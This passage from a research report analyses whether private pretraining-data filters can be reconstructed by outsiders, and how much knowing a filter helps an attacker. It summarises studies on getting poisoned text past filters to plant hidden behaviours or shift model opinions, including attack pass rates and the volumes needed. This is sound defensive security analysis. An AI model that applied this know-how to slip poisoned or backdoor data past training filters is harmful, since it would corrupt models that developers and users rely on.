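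Two other studies did measure usefulness. In *Selective Pre-training for Private Fine-tuning*, Yu, Gopi and colleagues (2023) built a text filter much like GPT-3's, using private emails as the reference set. They added noise while training the classifier, so it could score any number of web pages without further loss of privacy. At ε = 0.7, it distinguished emails from web text with an F1 score of 98.5%. An 82-million-parameter language model trained first on the selected text and then on the emails matched a 124-million-parameter model whose initial training used unselected text. The benefit may not extend to larger models. In *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning*, Chen, Afonja and colleagues (2026) interpret it as having disappeared at 355 million parameters.

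Chen, Afonja and colleagues' own method chooses mixture proportions, the share of training data that comes from each public source, and doesn't score individual documents. They used private chest X-rays to set the proportions for a model that detects diseases. At ε = 1 the model's average AUC was 0.717, compared with 0.723 when they chose the proportions without noise. With a second public collection, the figures were 0.711 and 0.712. They also attacked the proportions to estimate how much information about the X-rays leaked. Without noise, the leakage corresponded to an ε of at least 5.6 in the worst case, and with noise the highest estimate was 0.131. Even a short list of proportions can therefore reveal something about private examples, but protecting it with noise reduces performance only slightly. Protecting the scores of billions of documents may reduce performance much more.

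### What the attacker has to know already

Wahdany and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the pool, the selection algorithm and the candidates. The pool is often public, and developers sometimes disclose the algorithm. But the nearest-neighbor attack also requires the embedding model, since the attacker must compute the same similarities as the filter. The experiments used CLIP, a public model from OpenAI. A developer with a private embedding model would be harder to attack, though *Curation Leaks* doesn't test how much harder.

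Needing a list of candidates is a larger obstacle. The attacks can confirm that a particular scan or document was in the reference set, but they can't produce one that the attacker doesn't already have. They are useful for checking whether a hospital used a certain patient's scan, or whether a developer selected training data to resemble a public benchmark, as an auditor might suspect. They are little help in discovering the unknown hazardous documents behind a safety filter.

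All the experiments used images, and the studies of text examined slightly different questions. *Leaky Students* (2026) examined language models whose training was guided by reference answers that the models never received as input, and found that outsiders could still detect which answers had been used. *CoLA* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tried to infer whether a text had been in the pool at all, even if the filter had dropped it. Its attack had an AUC above 0.80 for a small language model. However, the attack scored texts by how they cluster with one another, without using the model's answers, so it may partly have detected differences between the two collections of text.

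Many text filters use fastText classifiers trained on hundreds of thousands of reference documents. Each document has only a small effect on the weights, so such a filter probably behaves more like averaging than nearest-neighbor selection and reveals less about any one document. A filter with a few hundred reference examples could reveal much more about each one.

Knowing some members of a reference set also does not necessarily give an attacker a copy of the filter. With nearest-neighbor selection it can, because the only items the attack cannot detect are those that influence no score. An attacker whose candidates included the whole reference set could recover every influential item and reproduce the filter's ranking of the existing pool. The copy could still give the wrong score to a new document whose closest match was an item the attack had missed. If the candidates covered only part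 of the reference set, the copy would also score every document too low if its closest match was not among the candidates.

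## Inferring a filter from a model's outputs and abilities

Developers of leading models usually don't publish the documents their filters kept or the scores the filters assigned. An outsider then has only the trained model, and can study the text it generates, how well it predicts particular documents, and which subjects it performs poorly on.

### Generated text

Mansour and Heckel, whose classifier could tell web datasets apart, also tested whether the differences persist in text generated by models trained on those datasets. They used three language models, each trained on a single dataset: Falcon-7B on RefinedWeb, DCLM-7B on DCLM's filtered data, and a smaller model on FineWeb-Edu. They generated 8,192 passages from each model, starting from a single token. The classifier, trained only on the original datasets, identified the right dataset for 89.15% of the generated passages, compared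 with 89.76% of real passages, so training had preserved nearly all of the difference.

This test identifies a dataset from a short list of candidates, so if a developer had used a private dataset, the classifier would still have assigned the text to one of the three. Mansour and Heckel also chose each starting token from those that begin documents in the model's training data, tokens an outsider might have to guess.

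Generated text is also an imperfect sample of the kept set. Mansour and Heckel trained classifiers to distinguish each dataset from text generated by a model trained on it, and the classifiers were right about 90% of the time. An outsider who labeled generated passages "kept" and ordinary web pages "dropped" could therefore train a detector of machine-written text instead of a surrogate filter.

The same approach can estimate mixture proportions. SlimPajama, a refined version of RedPajama, which recreates LLaMA's training data, has seven sources. Its developers released one model trained on all seven and another trained on only four. Mansour and Heckel classified 2,048 passages from each model and counted how many resembled each source. Most of the estimates were close to the true shares. When they tested the four-source model with a classifier covering all seven sources, it assigned almost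 nothing to arXiv or Stack Exchange, which were absent from the model's training data. But it assigned some Common Crawl text to C4, which was also absent.

### Correcting the classifier's mistakes

Counting passages gives biased estimates if the classifier tends to mistake one domain for another. Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *LLMSurgeon*, measure those mistakes first and then subtract their effect:

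1. Train a classifier on documents from each domain, such as web pages, code and books.
2. Run it on other documents whose domain is known. Record the average probability it gives to domain j when the true domain is i. These averages form a table C, called the confusion matrix.
3. Have the target model generate text from neutral prompts, and average the classifier's probabilities over all of it. Call the resulting list p.
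4. Find the shares π that would produce p, given the mistakes recorded in C. The shares must be non-negative and add up to one.

If a share π₁ of the generated text comes from domain one, that domain contributes π₁ times the first row of C to the average. The other domains contribute in the same way, so Cᵀπ = p. Because of sampling error, this equation may have no exact solution that meets the constraints, so Luo and colleagues choose the permitted shares that minimize the squared difference between the two sides.

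Here is an example with two domains.

| True domain | Average probability for domain one | Average probability for domain two |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Two | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Suppose the average over the generated text is p = (0.66, 0.34). Then 0.9π₁ + 0.3π₂ = 0.66, and π₂ = 1 − π₁. Substituting gives 0.6π₁ = 0.36, so π = (0.6, 0.4). Using p as the estimate would have put domain one's share at 66% instead of 60%.

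The correction also magnifies errors in p. In this example, an error of 0.01 in p becomes an error of 0.017 in π₁, because the last step divides by 0.6. If the domains were more similar, with rows (0.55, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.55), the last step would divide by 0.1, and the same error in p would become an error of 0.1 in π₁.

Luo and colleagues tested the method on models whose developers had published their mixtures. They measured the overlap between the true and estimated shares, which is one minus half the sum of the absolute differences. If the true split is 70/30 and the estimate is 60/40, the overlap is 90%.

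| Domains | Models | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 6 broad types of text | LLaMA 7B and 65B, OLMo 1B | 94–95% |
| The same 6 types | Amber 13B | 79% |
| 17 sources in The Pile | GPT-Neo and two Pythia models | 62–66% |
| 87 programming languages | StarCoder | 30% |

The highest overlaps are weak evidence of accuracy, because web pages make up most of the data. OLMo 2's training data was 95.5% web text by Luo and colleagues' categories, so an outsider who guessed "all web" would have had an overlap of 95.5%, compared with LLMSurgeon's 89.2%. Estimates of small shares can also be badly wrong when the overlap is high. For OLMo 1B, the overlap was 94.5%, but the method estimated that arXiv papers made up 0.09% of the data when the true figure was 2.3%.

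The choice of prompts matters too. For OLMo 1B, replacing neutral prompts with ones that asked for explanatory writing cut the overlap to 23%.

When Luo and colleagues tried to estimate C4 and Common Crawl as separate domains, the overlap for the smaller LLaMA model fell from 95% to 42%. This failure is especially relevant to filters because C4 is a filtered subset of Common Crawl. The method could distinguish code from web pages, but it couldn't reliably distinguish web text that had passed C4's filter from other text from the same crawl.

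Luo and colleagues also tested whether the method could estimate the share of toxic text in training data. They trained small models on data that was 5%, 10% or 20% toxic and got estimates of 7.9%, 12.0% and 22.7%. The estimates ranked the datasets correctly, but each was two to three points too high. An error of that size could hide the effect of a safety filter that had reduced toxic text from 2% of the data to zero.

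### From proportions to a filter

To learn about a filter from mixture proportions, an outsider has to compare them with the pool. Let q₁ and q₂ be the shares of the two domains in the pool, and k₁ and k₂ the filter's keep rates for them. If filtering is the only thing that changed the proportions, each domain's share of the training data is proportional to its share of the pool times its keep rate. Therefore:

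k₁/k₂ = (π₁/π₂) / (q₁/q₂)

Suppose domain one made up 40% of the pool and, as in the example above, 60% of the training data. The odds of domain one against domain two rose from 0.4/0.6 to 0.6/0.4, a factor of 2.25, so the filter was 2.25 times as likely to keep a document from domain one as a document from domain two. This ratio is sensitive to errors in the estimated training share. If the true share were 55% or 65%, the ratio would be 1.8 or 2.8.

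Even an exact ratio doesn't determine the keep rates, which could be 90% and 40%, or 2.25% and 1%. More importantly, the ratio doesn't show which documents the filter kept within each domain. Here are four ways to turn a pool of 400,000 documents from domain one and 600,000 from domain two into training data with a 60/40 split.

| What the developer did | Domain one | Domain two |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the best 22.5% of domain one and the best 10% of domain two | 90,000 | 60,000 |
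| Kept the worst 22.5% and the worst 10% | 90,000 | 60,000 |
| Kept a random 22.5% and a random 10% | 90,000 | 60,000 |
| Filtered nothing, but used domain one 2.25 times as often | 900,000 | 600,000 |

The first two filters keep no documents in common but produce identical mixture proportions. The last row uses deliberate reweighting instead of a filter. Such reweighting is common. For example, the Olmo 3 developers set each topic's share with a separate procedure, so the topic shares in their data reflect both that procedure and the quality classifier.

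Dividing the pool into more domains would reveal more about the filter. With 87 domains, an outsider gets 86 ratios, and if every document were its own domain, the ratios would describe the filter's decisions completely. But the estimates get worse as the domains get narrower and more alike, as LLMSurgeon's results for programming languages show. Mixture estimates are therefore most useful for broad questions, such as whether a developer's pipeline greatly reduced the share of books or code.

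### Labels for single documents

Membership inference tries to determine, one document at a time, whether a model was trained on it. If it worked well, an outsider could label every document in the pool "kept" or "dropped" and train a surrogate filter on those labels, just as if the developer had released the kept set. Training on a document makes a model slightly better at predicting it, so the simplest attack checks how much probability the model gives to the document's tokens. The attack requires either the model's weights or a service that reports those probabilities.

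The main difficulty is that a model can easily predict some documents even if it did not train on them. The Zlib attack corrects for this by measuring how much an ordinary compression program can shrink the text. Stronger attacks use a reference model, a similar model that did not train on the document.

In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) ran a test very close to the one an outsider would need to copy a filter. OLMo 2's web text came from DCLM's dataset, so its documents had all scored at least 0.01811 on a fastText classifier. They took 150 documents just above that threshold and 150 just below it, matched them for length and vocabulary, and used membership-inference attacks to try to identify which ones the model had trained on. The attacks had an average AUC of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. The more effective ones averaged 0.62, even though the kept documents each appeared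 nine times in the training data.

The resulting labels would be noisy. As a rough estimate, if half of the documents are kept and the attack's scores for kept and dropped documents follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.62 allows an outsider to label about 59% of documents correctly. Correct labels then outnumber wrong ones by about 17 percentage points, so any pattern in the filter's decisions appears at about 17% of its true strength. Detecting it as clearly as with perfect labels would take about 35 times as many documents (1/0.17²).

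A web crawl could supply that many documents if the errors were random, but the errors probably depend on the text. Shi and colleagues repeated their tests without matching the two groups for quality, date or vocabulary. On mathematical web pages, this raised the AUC of the simplest attack by 0.29 and lowered Zlib's by 0.31. Kept and dropped documents differ by design, so an outsider comparing them would have trouble separating the effect of training from the effect of the text. A surrogate trained on such labels could learn which documents the attack tends to label as training data instead of which ones the filter keeps.

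Extra computing power helps only to a limited extent. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models on parts of C4, the largest with about a billion parameters. Their attack compared the target model with 128 reference models. Under ordinary training conditions, its AUC never reached 0.7, and for the largest target it was 0.553. Repetition made documents easier to detect. Training one small model twice on half the data, instead of once on all of it, raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744.

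The best reference model would be identical to the target except for the documents in question. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) achieved almost exactly this in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated the 50-billion-token second stage of training for a small OLMo 2 model, using the official data in the official order, but replaced about 0.1% of the tokens with documents of their own. They chose these documents by coin flip, one from each of 7,814 matched pairs. The Allen Institute's official model served as the reference.

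The table gives results for documents the model saw once. The last column shows the number of matched pairs needed for an 80% chance of detecting that the model trained on a collection.

| Reference model | AUC | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Published checkpoint from before the second stage | 0.603 | 87 |
| Official model trained on the same data in a different order | 0.745 | 14 |
| Official model identical except for the replaced text | 0.767 | 13 |

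Without a reference model, no attack had an AUC above 0.566. Even with the best reference model, the attack identified only 3.8% of the documents used in training when it wrongly flagged 1% of the others. Adjusting for the noise in each document's score raised the share identified to 8.8%. If a filter keeps 10% of its pool, only about 30% of the documents flagged at the unadjusted rates would be ones the filter kept.

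Short, formulaic text was easier to detect. With a separate threshold for each type of document, the attack detected 52% of Stack Exchange posts but only 5.5% of full arXiv papers. An outsider could therefore get better labels for some types of document than for others, and would need known non-members of each type to set the thresholds.

Testing a whole collection is more promising for an auditor because it needs only a small number of pairs. In principle, an auditor could test whether a developer's filter let through documents from a certain website without deciding about any one page. But the test needs comparable documents that the model is known not to have trained on, and it has to account for what the model learns from similar text. Training once on an arXiv paper raised the log-probability of its tokens by an average of 0.023 more than for a matched paper left out of training. Training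 on similar papers also raised the log-probability of papers the model never saw, by 0.042. If a filter removed one medical website and kept several similar ones, the model could still get better at predicting the removed site's pages. Testing more pages from that site wouldn't eliminate this error.

An outsider could also plant distinctive text in the pool beforehand, as in the final-model attack in *Curation Leaks*, but a single copy would be hard to detect from the model. Banaei and colleagues' attack detected 79% of arXiv papers that the model had been trained on eight times, compared with 6% of those it had been trained on once. Duplicate removal would usually prevent planted text from being repeated that often.

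### Missing abilities

A safety filter is meant to keep a model from learning about certain subjects, so tests of knowledge may reveal its effects. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested their CBRN filter by comparing models trained with and without it. They drew the filtered set from a larger starting collection so that both models trained on the same number of examples. Accuracy on hazardous questions was 33.7% without the filter and 30.8% with it. They describe this as a 33% reduction because they measure accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing: (33.7 − 30.8)/(33.7 − 25) = 0.33. Scores for general academic knowledge, prose and code did not fall significantly.

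An outsider would look for low scores on one subject and normal scores on related ones. But the difference here was only 2.9 percentage points. If the two models' answers were independent, each model would have to answer about 2,000 questions for a difference that size to reach the usual 95% margin of error. An outsider without access to the unfiltered model would also have to estimate what the filtered model would have scored without the filter, and other models of similar ability can easily differ by three points for unrelated reasons.

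Outsiders may also be unable to detect a much larger reduction. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, after removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results of Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
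|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removals | 90.5% |

The removals doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but an outsider who compared the released model with its predecessor would have seen hacking ability more than double. The gap of less than five points between the released model and DeepSeek's would have been weak evidence of anything. The size of the removals' effect is known only because Moonshot disclosed the 90.5% success rate without them.

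Moonshot also made these cuts in later stages of training, not in the model's original web data. Its announcement on the Kimi blog describes K3.1 Pro as a version of K3 with much more post-training, the later training that shapes a finished model's skills and behavior. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot removed security material from an intermediate stage of training and from the tasks it used for reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for success, but kept general coding tasks in both. An outsider couldn't tell from the score alone at which stage Moonshot had removed the material.

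A model can also be weak in a subject for reasons unrelated to filtering. K3, the earlier model, did poorly on hacking tests compared with leading American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* connects this to allegations that Moonshot had trained K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* attributes the gap more to unreliability on long tasks than to missing security knowledge. A model might also know a subject well but refuse questions about it because its developer trained it to.

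### Why a gap doesn't show the boundary

Suppose an outsider establishes that a developer filtered out text about dangerous pathogens. The filter might have removed only laboratory protocols, every paper that named one of the pathogens, or a random half of all microbiology text. Each of these filters could lower the same test score by the same amount, even though they would treat a news report on an outbreak differently.

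Chen and colleagues compared their chosen classifier with a version that also flagged documents containing names from a list of hazardous terms. The two filters had similar effects on scores for hazardous and harmless knowledge, so an outsider could not have told from those scores whether the developer had such a list. A change of threshold would also be hard to distinguish from a change in the classifier, since either can make the drop in scores larger or smaller. No test of gpt-oss's abilities could have shown that OpenAI had reused GPT-4o's CBRN filters for it.

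An outsider could narrow the possibilities by testing the model on many small topics around the suspected subject and seeing where its scores begin to fall. But a fact can appear in thousands of documents, and a model may learn it from the few that the filter missed. It may also work out an answer from related facts that the filter allowed. The edge of the model's knowledge can therefore be far from the filter's boundary. The model will also score low on some topics because little was written about them, and an outsider could easily mistake this for filtering.

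### Later training and synthetic data

The model that outsiders see has usually gone through several stages of training since the filter was applied, and a document's effect on the model fades as training continues. Banaei and colleagues tracked this effect and found that documents inserted near the beginning of a training stage retained at most 21% of their peak effect by the end of the stage, compared with 82% for those inserted near the end. The later documents had a smaller effect to begin with, because the model was by then changing less with each example. These two differences nearly canceled out, so early and late documents had similar effects on the final model.

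These traces largely survived post-training. Banaei and colleagues put both of their models through the full official post-training procedure, and 89% of the average effect remained. Generated text changed more. In a two-way test between RefinedWeb and DCLM, Mansour and Heckel's classifier correctly identified 97.4% of passages from the original models, but 89.1% from versions trained to follow instructions.

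Neutral samples are also harder to collect from chat models, which tend to respond to a single token by offering help instead of producing something like a web page. Luo and colleagues warn that extensive post-training can distort their estimates, because a model's outputs may no longer reflect the proportions of its original training data.

Synthetic data, meaning text written by another model, causes a different problem because it can make the two models' outputs harder to tell apart. Mansour and Heckel trained a version of Alibaba's Qwen model on 30,000 answers written by GPT-4o. A classifier could tell the two models' answers apart 97.4% of the time before this training and 79.8% of the time afterwards. With one set of prompts, their standard classifier could not distinguish DeepSeek-V3 from GPT-4o at all, and they suggest that DeepSeek may have trained its model on GPT-4o's answers.

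Gaps in knowledge may pass from one model to another in the same way. If a developer trains a model heavily on text from another model that knows little about a subject or refuses to discuss it, the new model may be weak in that subject even if its developer never filtered it out. An outsider would then be seeing the effects of another company's decisions. Synthetic text can also fill a gap, for example when a developer filters out web pages about biology and replaces them with generated textbooks.

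Training on related subjects can restore an ability even if none of the removed text is put back. According to Maier, Moonshot found that hacking skill had grown as a by-product of general training. Despite the removals, the released K3.1 Pro solved more than twice as many hacking tasks as K3.

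## How much an attacker would gain from knowing the filter

How much an attacker would gain from an accurate copy of a filter depends largely on how often the filter already lets harmful text into the training set.

### Measuring what secrecy is worth

The security value of a filter's secrecy is the difference between two pass rates for harmful text:

value of secrecy = pass rate if the writer knows the filter − pass rate if the writer doesn't

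Both rates must be measured on text that has the same harmful purpose and keeps its effect. An attacker who replaced a false claim with a true one might get more text past the filter but would gain nothing.

If 40% of an attacker's text passes without knowledge of the filter and 90% passes with it, secrecy lowers the pass rate by 50 percentage points. The ratio of the two rates is also useful because it shows how much less the attacker would have to publish. To get n documents into the training set, an attacker has to publish about n/p of them, where p is the pass rate, so going from 40% to 90% would cut that number by a factor of 2.25.

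Knowing the filter can multiply an attacker's pass rate by at most 1/p, where p is the pass rate without that knowledge, because no pass rate can exceed 100%. It can at most double a pass rate of 50%, but it could raise a pass rate of 1% a hundredfold. A developer can therefore put an upper limit on the value of secrecy just by testing harmful text from writers who know nothing about the filter.

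### Comments on ordinary web pages

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimated such pass rates with a method called HalfLife. The attacker it considers posts comments on other people's websites and hopes that a crawler will collect the pages. The researchers took pages from Common Crawl, replaced existing comments with their own, and ran the pages through the public tools used to prepare Olmo 3's training data. They posted nothing on real sites. The inserted comments averaged 37.5 words.

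| Stage | Share that gets through |
|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% |
| Text extraction preserves the comment | 71.9% |
| The page passes the rules | 28.8% |
| The page passes the language filter | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% |

Each percentage applies to the pages that got through the stage before. The last three stages together let through 5.5% of the pages that reach them, and all five let through 0.13% of crawled pages, about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Olmo 3's data (0.067%). The 3.4% may overstate the opportunity, since some sites block automated posting, but this wouldn't change the filter's pass rates.

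Pages with their natural comments passed the last three stages 7.2% of the time, and Graf and colleagues found no significant effect from replacing those comments with harmful ones. The filter scores whole pages, and a 37-word comment is usually a small part of one, so whether a page passed depended mostly on the rest of its text.

Graf and colleagues assume that the attacker has no access to the developer's code, data or model but, like anyone else, can run publicly released filtering tools. To test whether running the filter helps, they had a language model revise the comments over several rounds and told it after each round which ones had survived the real filter. Survival did not rise significantly. This is the closest published measurement of how much knowing a filter helps an attacker with text of this kind. A more capable attacker might have done better, and the language model was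 already trying to pass the filter in the first round.

For some routes into the training data, such as web advertising, an attacker would gain nothing from knowing the classifier because their text would never reach it. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in archived pages and found no text advertisements, because the advertisements load only after a browser runs the page's code.

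### A limit of about two

Perfect knowledge of the quality classifier would increase an attacker's inclusion rate by a factor of at most about 2.1, from 0.13% of pages to 0.28%. Graf and colleagues did not calculate this limit, but it follows from their stage rates if we assume that the attacker could get every page past the classifier and that the pass rates at the other stages would stay the same. The classifier's pass rate would then rise from 47.1% to 100%, which multiplies inclusion by 1/0.471.

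The same calculation works for the other stages.

| What the attacker can pass every time | Current pass rate | Largest possible increase |
|---|---|---|
| Quality classifier | 47.1% | 2.1 times |
| Language filter | 40.4% | 2.5 times |
| Rules | 28.8% | 3.5 times |
| All three | 5.5% | 18 times |

The real gain from knowing the classifier would probably be well below 2.1, because someone who controls only a comment can't guarantee the score of the whole page. But the limit rests on three assumptions:

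- Knowledge of the classifier doesn't change the pass rates at earlier stages. This could fail if pages with high quality scores also pass the rules more often.
- An attacker who knew nothing about the filter would pass the classifier about 47.1% of the time. The natural comments suggest that this is not too high. If their 7.2% is the right starting point, and those pages pass the first two filters at the same rates, the limit falls to about 1.6.
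- Each admitted page counts once, however often the developer uses it in training.

The last assumption matters because a pipeline like the one in *Olmo 3* can repeat its best documents up to seven times, and *Beam Model Technical Report* adopts the same framework. If an ordinary admitted page appeared once and the attacker could push every page into the top group, the number of copies could rise by a factor of at most 2.1 × 7, or about 15. A short comment is unlikely to move a page that far, but an attacker who wrote the whole page would have more control.

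How much a doubling would help the attacker depends on the goal. Graf and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 250 poisoned documents can be enough to plant a hidden behavior. To get 250 into the training set, an attacker would have to post about 190,000 pages at the measured inclusion rate, or about 88,000 with perfect knowledge of the classifier. Someone with automated posting tools could plausibly manage either, so secrecy would make the attack more work without preventing it.

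A doubling would matter even less for shifting a model's opinions. Graf and colleagues trained models on text that favored one company over a competitor, then measured how often the models preferred that company. These are the results for their largest model, which has 1.3 billion parameters.

| Share of training tokens from the attacker | After initial training | After chat training |
|---|---|---|
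| None | 52.5% | 51.3% |
| 0.001% | 63.7% | 53.6% |
| 0.01% | 71.2% | 54.6% |
| 0.1% | 71.5% | 54.0% |

Increasing the amount of poisoned text tenfold, from 0.001% to 0.01%, added 7.5 points before chat training and one point after it. Doubling the amount would presumably add less.

### Harmful text that already looks good

A quality filter may do nothing to stop harmful text if the harm is in what the text claims. *Anti-AI in the Wild*, the November 2026 study of crawler traps, also tested Poison Fountain, a service that feeds crawlers text and code with deliberate errors. The researchers collected 2,000 of its responses and checked a sample by hand. About two thirds of the code samples had at least one defect, such as broken logic or misuse of a real programming interface.

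They then ran the service's code through the public pipeline behind StarCoder2, a model for writing code. The pipeline kept 93.6% of that code, compared with 95.0% of unfiltered code from GitHub. Among the audited samples, 66.5% were defective before filtering and 65.2% afterwards, so the pipeline barely separated defective code from the rest. Perfect knowledge of the pipeline could raise the pass rate by a factor of at most 1.07.

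The results for prose were less uniform. DCLM's quality classifier scored 42.6% of the service's text above its threshold, compared with 11.2% of ordinary English pages from the crawl. Most of the text reads like technical documentation, and the classifier cannot check facts. By the same arithmetic, knowing the classifier could multiply the pass rate by at most 2.3.

C4's complete pipeline kept 50.8% of the same text, FineWeb's kept 13.0% and DCLM's kept 0.1%. A single formatting rule caused most of the removals, and it removed genuine technical documentation at an even higher rate. The rule was a much bigger obstacle for this text than the classifier, so a limit calculated for the classifier alone is a poor guide to the pipeline as a whole. But the rule is public, so its effect doesn't depend on secrecy.

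Poisoned text passed the filters about as often as clean text. The study ran three published attacks through the filters, and each poisoned collection's survival rate was within 6.4 percentage points of its clean original's.

The same study also checked a real dataset, FineWeb, for pages from the Nepenthes crawler trap. Two of the Common Crawl crawls behind FineWeb contained 36 such pages in total, and one of them (2.8%) was in FineWeb. That is close to the 3.0% of archived Nepenthes pages that the study's copy of FineWeb's pipeline kept. The study tested only public pipelines, and no comparable check exists for a leading developer's private filter.

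### Text that the filter stops

Knowing the filter could help an attacker much more if it would normally reject their text. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier et al., 2025) describes texts that teach a model a secret response to a secret prompt, although neither appears in the training data. The method is meant to help dataset owners detect unauthorized training, but an attacker could use it to plant a hidden behavior. The texts worked when they made up less than 0.005% of the training tokens. However, they look like strings of unrelated words, and a public quality classifier from NVIDIA rated all of them low quality.

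Here the observed pass rate is zero, so the ratio has no upper limit, and keeping the filter secret could in principle lower an attacker's pass rate by up to 100 percentage points. The true pass rate may be slightly above zero. If the classifier rated 128 texts, the number Bouaziz and colleagues mention when describing how they made them, a true pass rate of up to about 2.3% would still be consistent with no passes. Even then, knowing the filter could multiply the pass rate by more than 40.

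That only shows how much room there is for improvement. Bouaziz and colleagues did not try to make the texts inconspicuous, though they expect further work could. But the strange wording may help make the texts effective, and they didn't test whether a more natural version would still work. If every version that passes the filter is harmless, knowing the filter doesn't help an attacker.

Some developers have a language model rephrase web pages before training on them, which creates a similar obstacle. When Graf and colleagues simulated this with pages that had already passed the quality filter, 65.3% of the pages with a claim favoring one company still made that claim afterwards, but strings of random characters survived in only 1.2%. An attacker who relied on such strings would gain little from knowing the filter if the developer rephrased the text after filtering.

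In *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) show that knowing a filter can greatly help an attacker who controls the whole text. They studied fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model further on a small set of examples. They mixed 100 harmful examples with 1,900 ordinary ones and used a public quality model to select the top 10%.

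| Harmful examples | Share that survived selection |
|---|---|
| Openly harmful | 0% |
| Harmless in appearance, chosen without regard to the selector | 12–39% |
| Started as openly harmful, optimized using the selector's scores | 91–92% |

The optimized examples still made models more harmful. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, models trained on the selected data averaged between 3.3 and 4.0, compared with about 1.7 for models trained on selected clean data. Strict selection also increased the harmful examples' share of the data, from 5% to nearly half if 91 of the 100 harmful examples were among the 200 selected.

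The optimized examples gained more than 90 percentage points over openly harmful ones, but much of that gain may have come from looking harmless, which doesn't require knowing the particular filter. The increase over harmless-looking examples was between 2.3 and 7.7 times. When Li, Chen and colleagues left out the stage that refined the examples for quality, the share with the selector's top score fell from 91% to 42%, but 88% still had one of the top two scores. Access to the scores therefore helped, though a large part of the success didn't depend on that stage.

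These results may not hold for web text. The attacker supplied complete examples, the dataset was small, and the test had nothing like the crawling, extraction and rules that removed most of the pages in HalfLife.

Disclosure may also weaken a safety filter more than a quality filter, because a good safety filter should stop most hazardous text from writers who know nothing about it. If it catches 95% of such documents, an attacker who knows the filter could raise the share that gets through from 5% to as much as 100%, a 20-fold increase. Whether an attacker could come close to that is unknown, because none of these studies tested a private safety filter.

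### An imperfect copy

An attacker rarely has the exact filter, so the value of knowing it depends in practice on how much of the gain a surrogate can provide. Some of that gain is available from general knowledge of what quality filters tend to prefer, which keeping a filter private doesn't hide. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) restyled 100,000 web documents in the same way, without tuning the changes to any classifier. Three public classifiers then accepted between 5% and 7% of the documents they had previously rejected. A fair estimate of the value of secrecy should therefore use an attacker with this general knowledge as its baseline.

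Knowing one filter can also help an attacker get past another. Li, Chen and colleagues optimized examples for one quality model, and these examples also survived filtering by two quality models not used in the optimization better than unoptimized examples did. An attacker might therefore get part of the benefit from a public filter without reconstructing the private one. However, all three quality models were meant to identify good examples, and a private filter with an unusual purpose might have less in common with public ones.

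A surrogate can also be unhelpful even if it agrees with the private filter on nearly all ordinary documents. Suppose the private filter keeps documents that score above 0.50, and the surrogate gives the same scores but has a threshold of 0.49. If only 1% of ordinary documents score between those values, the two agree 99% of the time. But if an attacker revises each harmful document only until the surrogate accepts it, the revised documents all score between 0.49 and 0.50, and the private filter rejects every one. An attacker who kept revising until the documents scored well above 0.49 would get more of them past the private filter.

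Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, analyze this effect for people who adapt to a classifier, such as loan applicants who try to improve their credit scores. They define the "price of opacity" as follows:

price of opacity = error rate when people adapt to their own estimate of the classifier − error rate when they adapt to the published classifier

Ghalme and colleagues prove that a classifier can make more mistakes when it is secret than when it is published, even if people's estimates of it are quite accurate, because many of them may move into the small region where the estimate is wrong. Qualified applicants can then miss a threshold they would have met under a published rule.

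The analysis shows that secrecy and accuracy can conflict, and that a developer who keeps the rule private also has more trouble predicting how people will respond to it. It doesn't show that publishing a training filter would make the filter safer. The measure counts wrongly rejected applicants as well as wrongly accepted ones, and few honest web authors write with a training filter in mind. For a developer worried mainly about attackers, secrecy helps when the attackers' surrogate misleads them.

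### What a direct test would compare

No published study appears to have measured how often an attacker with a reconstructed copy of a private training filter can get harmful text past the original. Such a study could follow research on other classifiers. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017) compares attackers with complete knowledge of a malware detector to attackers who have only a surrogate trained on similar data. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017), on Android malware detection, uses the attack with perfect knowledge as an upper bound for judging weaker attacks.

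For a training filter, the researchers would give several groups of writers the same harmful goals but different amounts of information about the filter. They would then run all the texts through the real pipeline in isolation, so that none could reach a training set. The numbers below are invented to show how the researchers would interpret the results.

| What the writers have | Pass rate |
|---|---|
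| General knowledge of public filters | 20% |
| A surrogate for the private filter | 50% |
| The private filter itself | 80% |

Secrecy would lower the pass rate by 60 percentage points for writers without a surrogate (80 − 20) and by 30 points for writers with one (80 − 50), so the reconstruction would have removed half of secrecy's protection. If the surrogate group's pass rate were 25% instead, the filter would still be effectively private, even if the surrogate agreed with it on 99% of ordinary pages.

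The researchers would also have to train models on the texts that passed, to check that those texts still had their harmful effect. They would need to report results separately for natural and unnatural text, because filters treat the two so differently. To reliably detect a difference between pass rates of 40% and 50%, the study would need about 390 independent texts in each group. A developer could run the study on its own filter, and outside researchers could run it on an open one such as GneissWeb's by withholding the published rule from some of the writers.

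## Which parts of a filter are worth keeping secret

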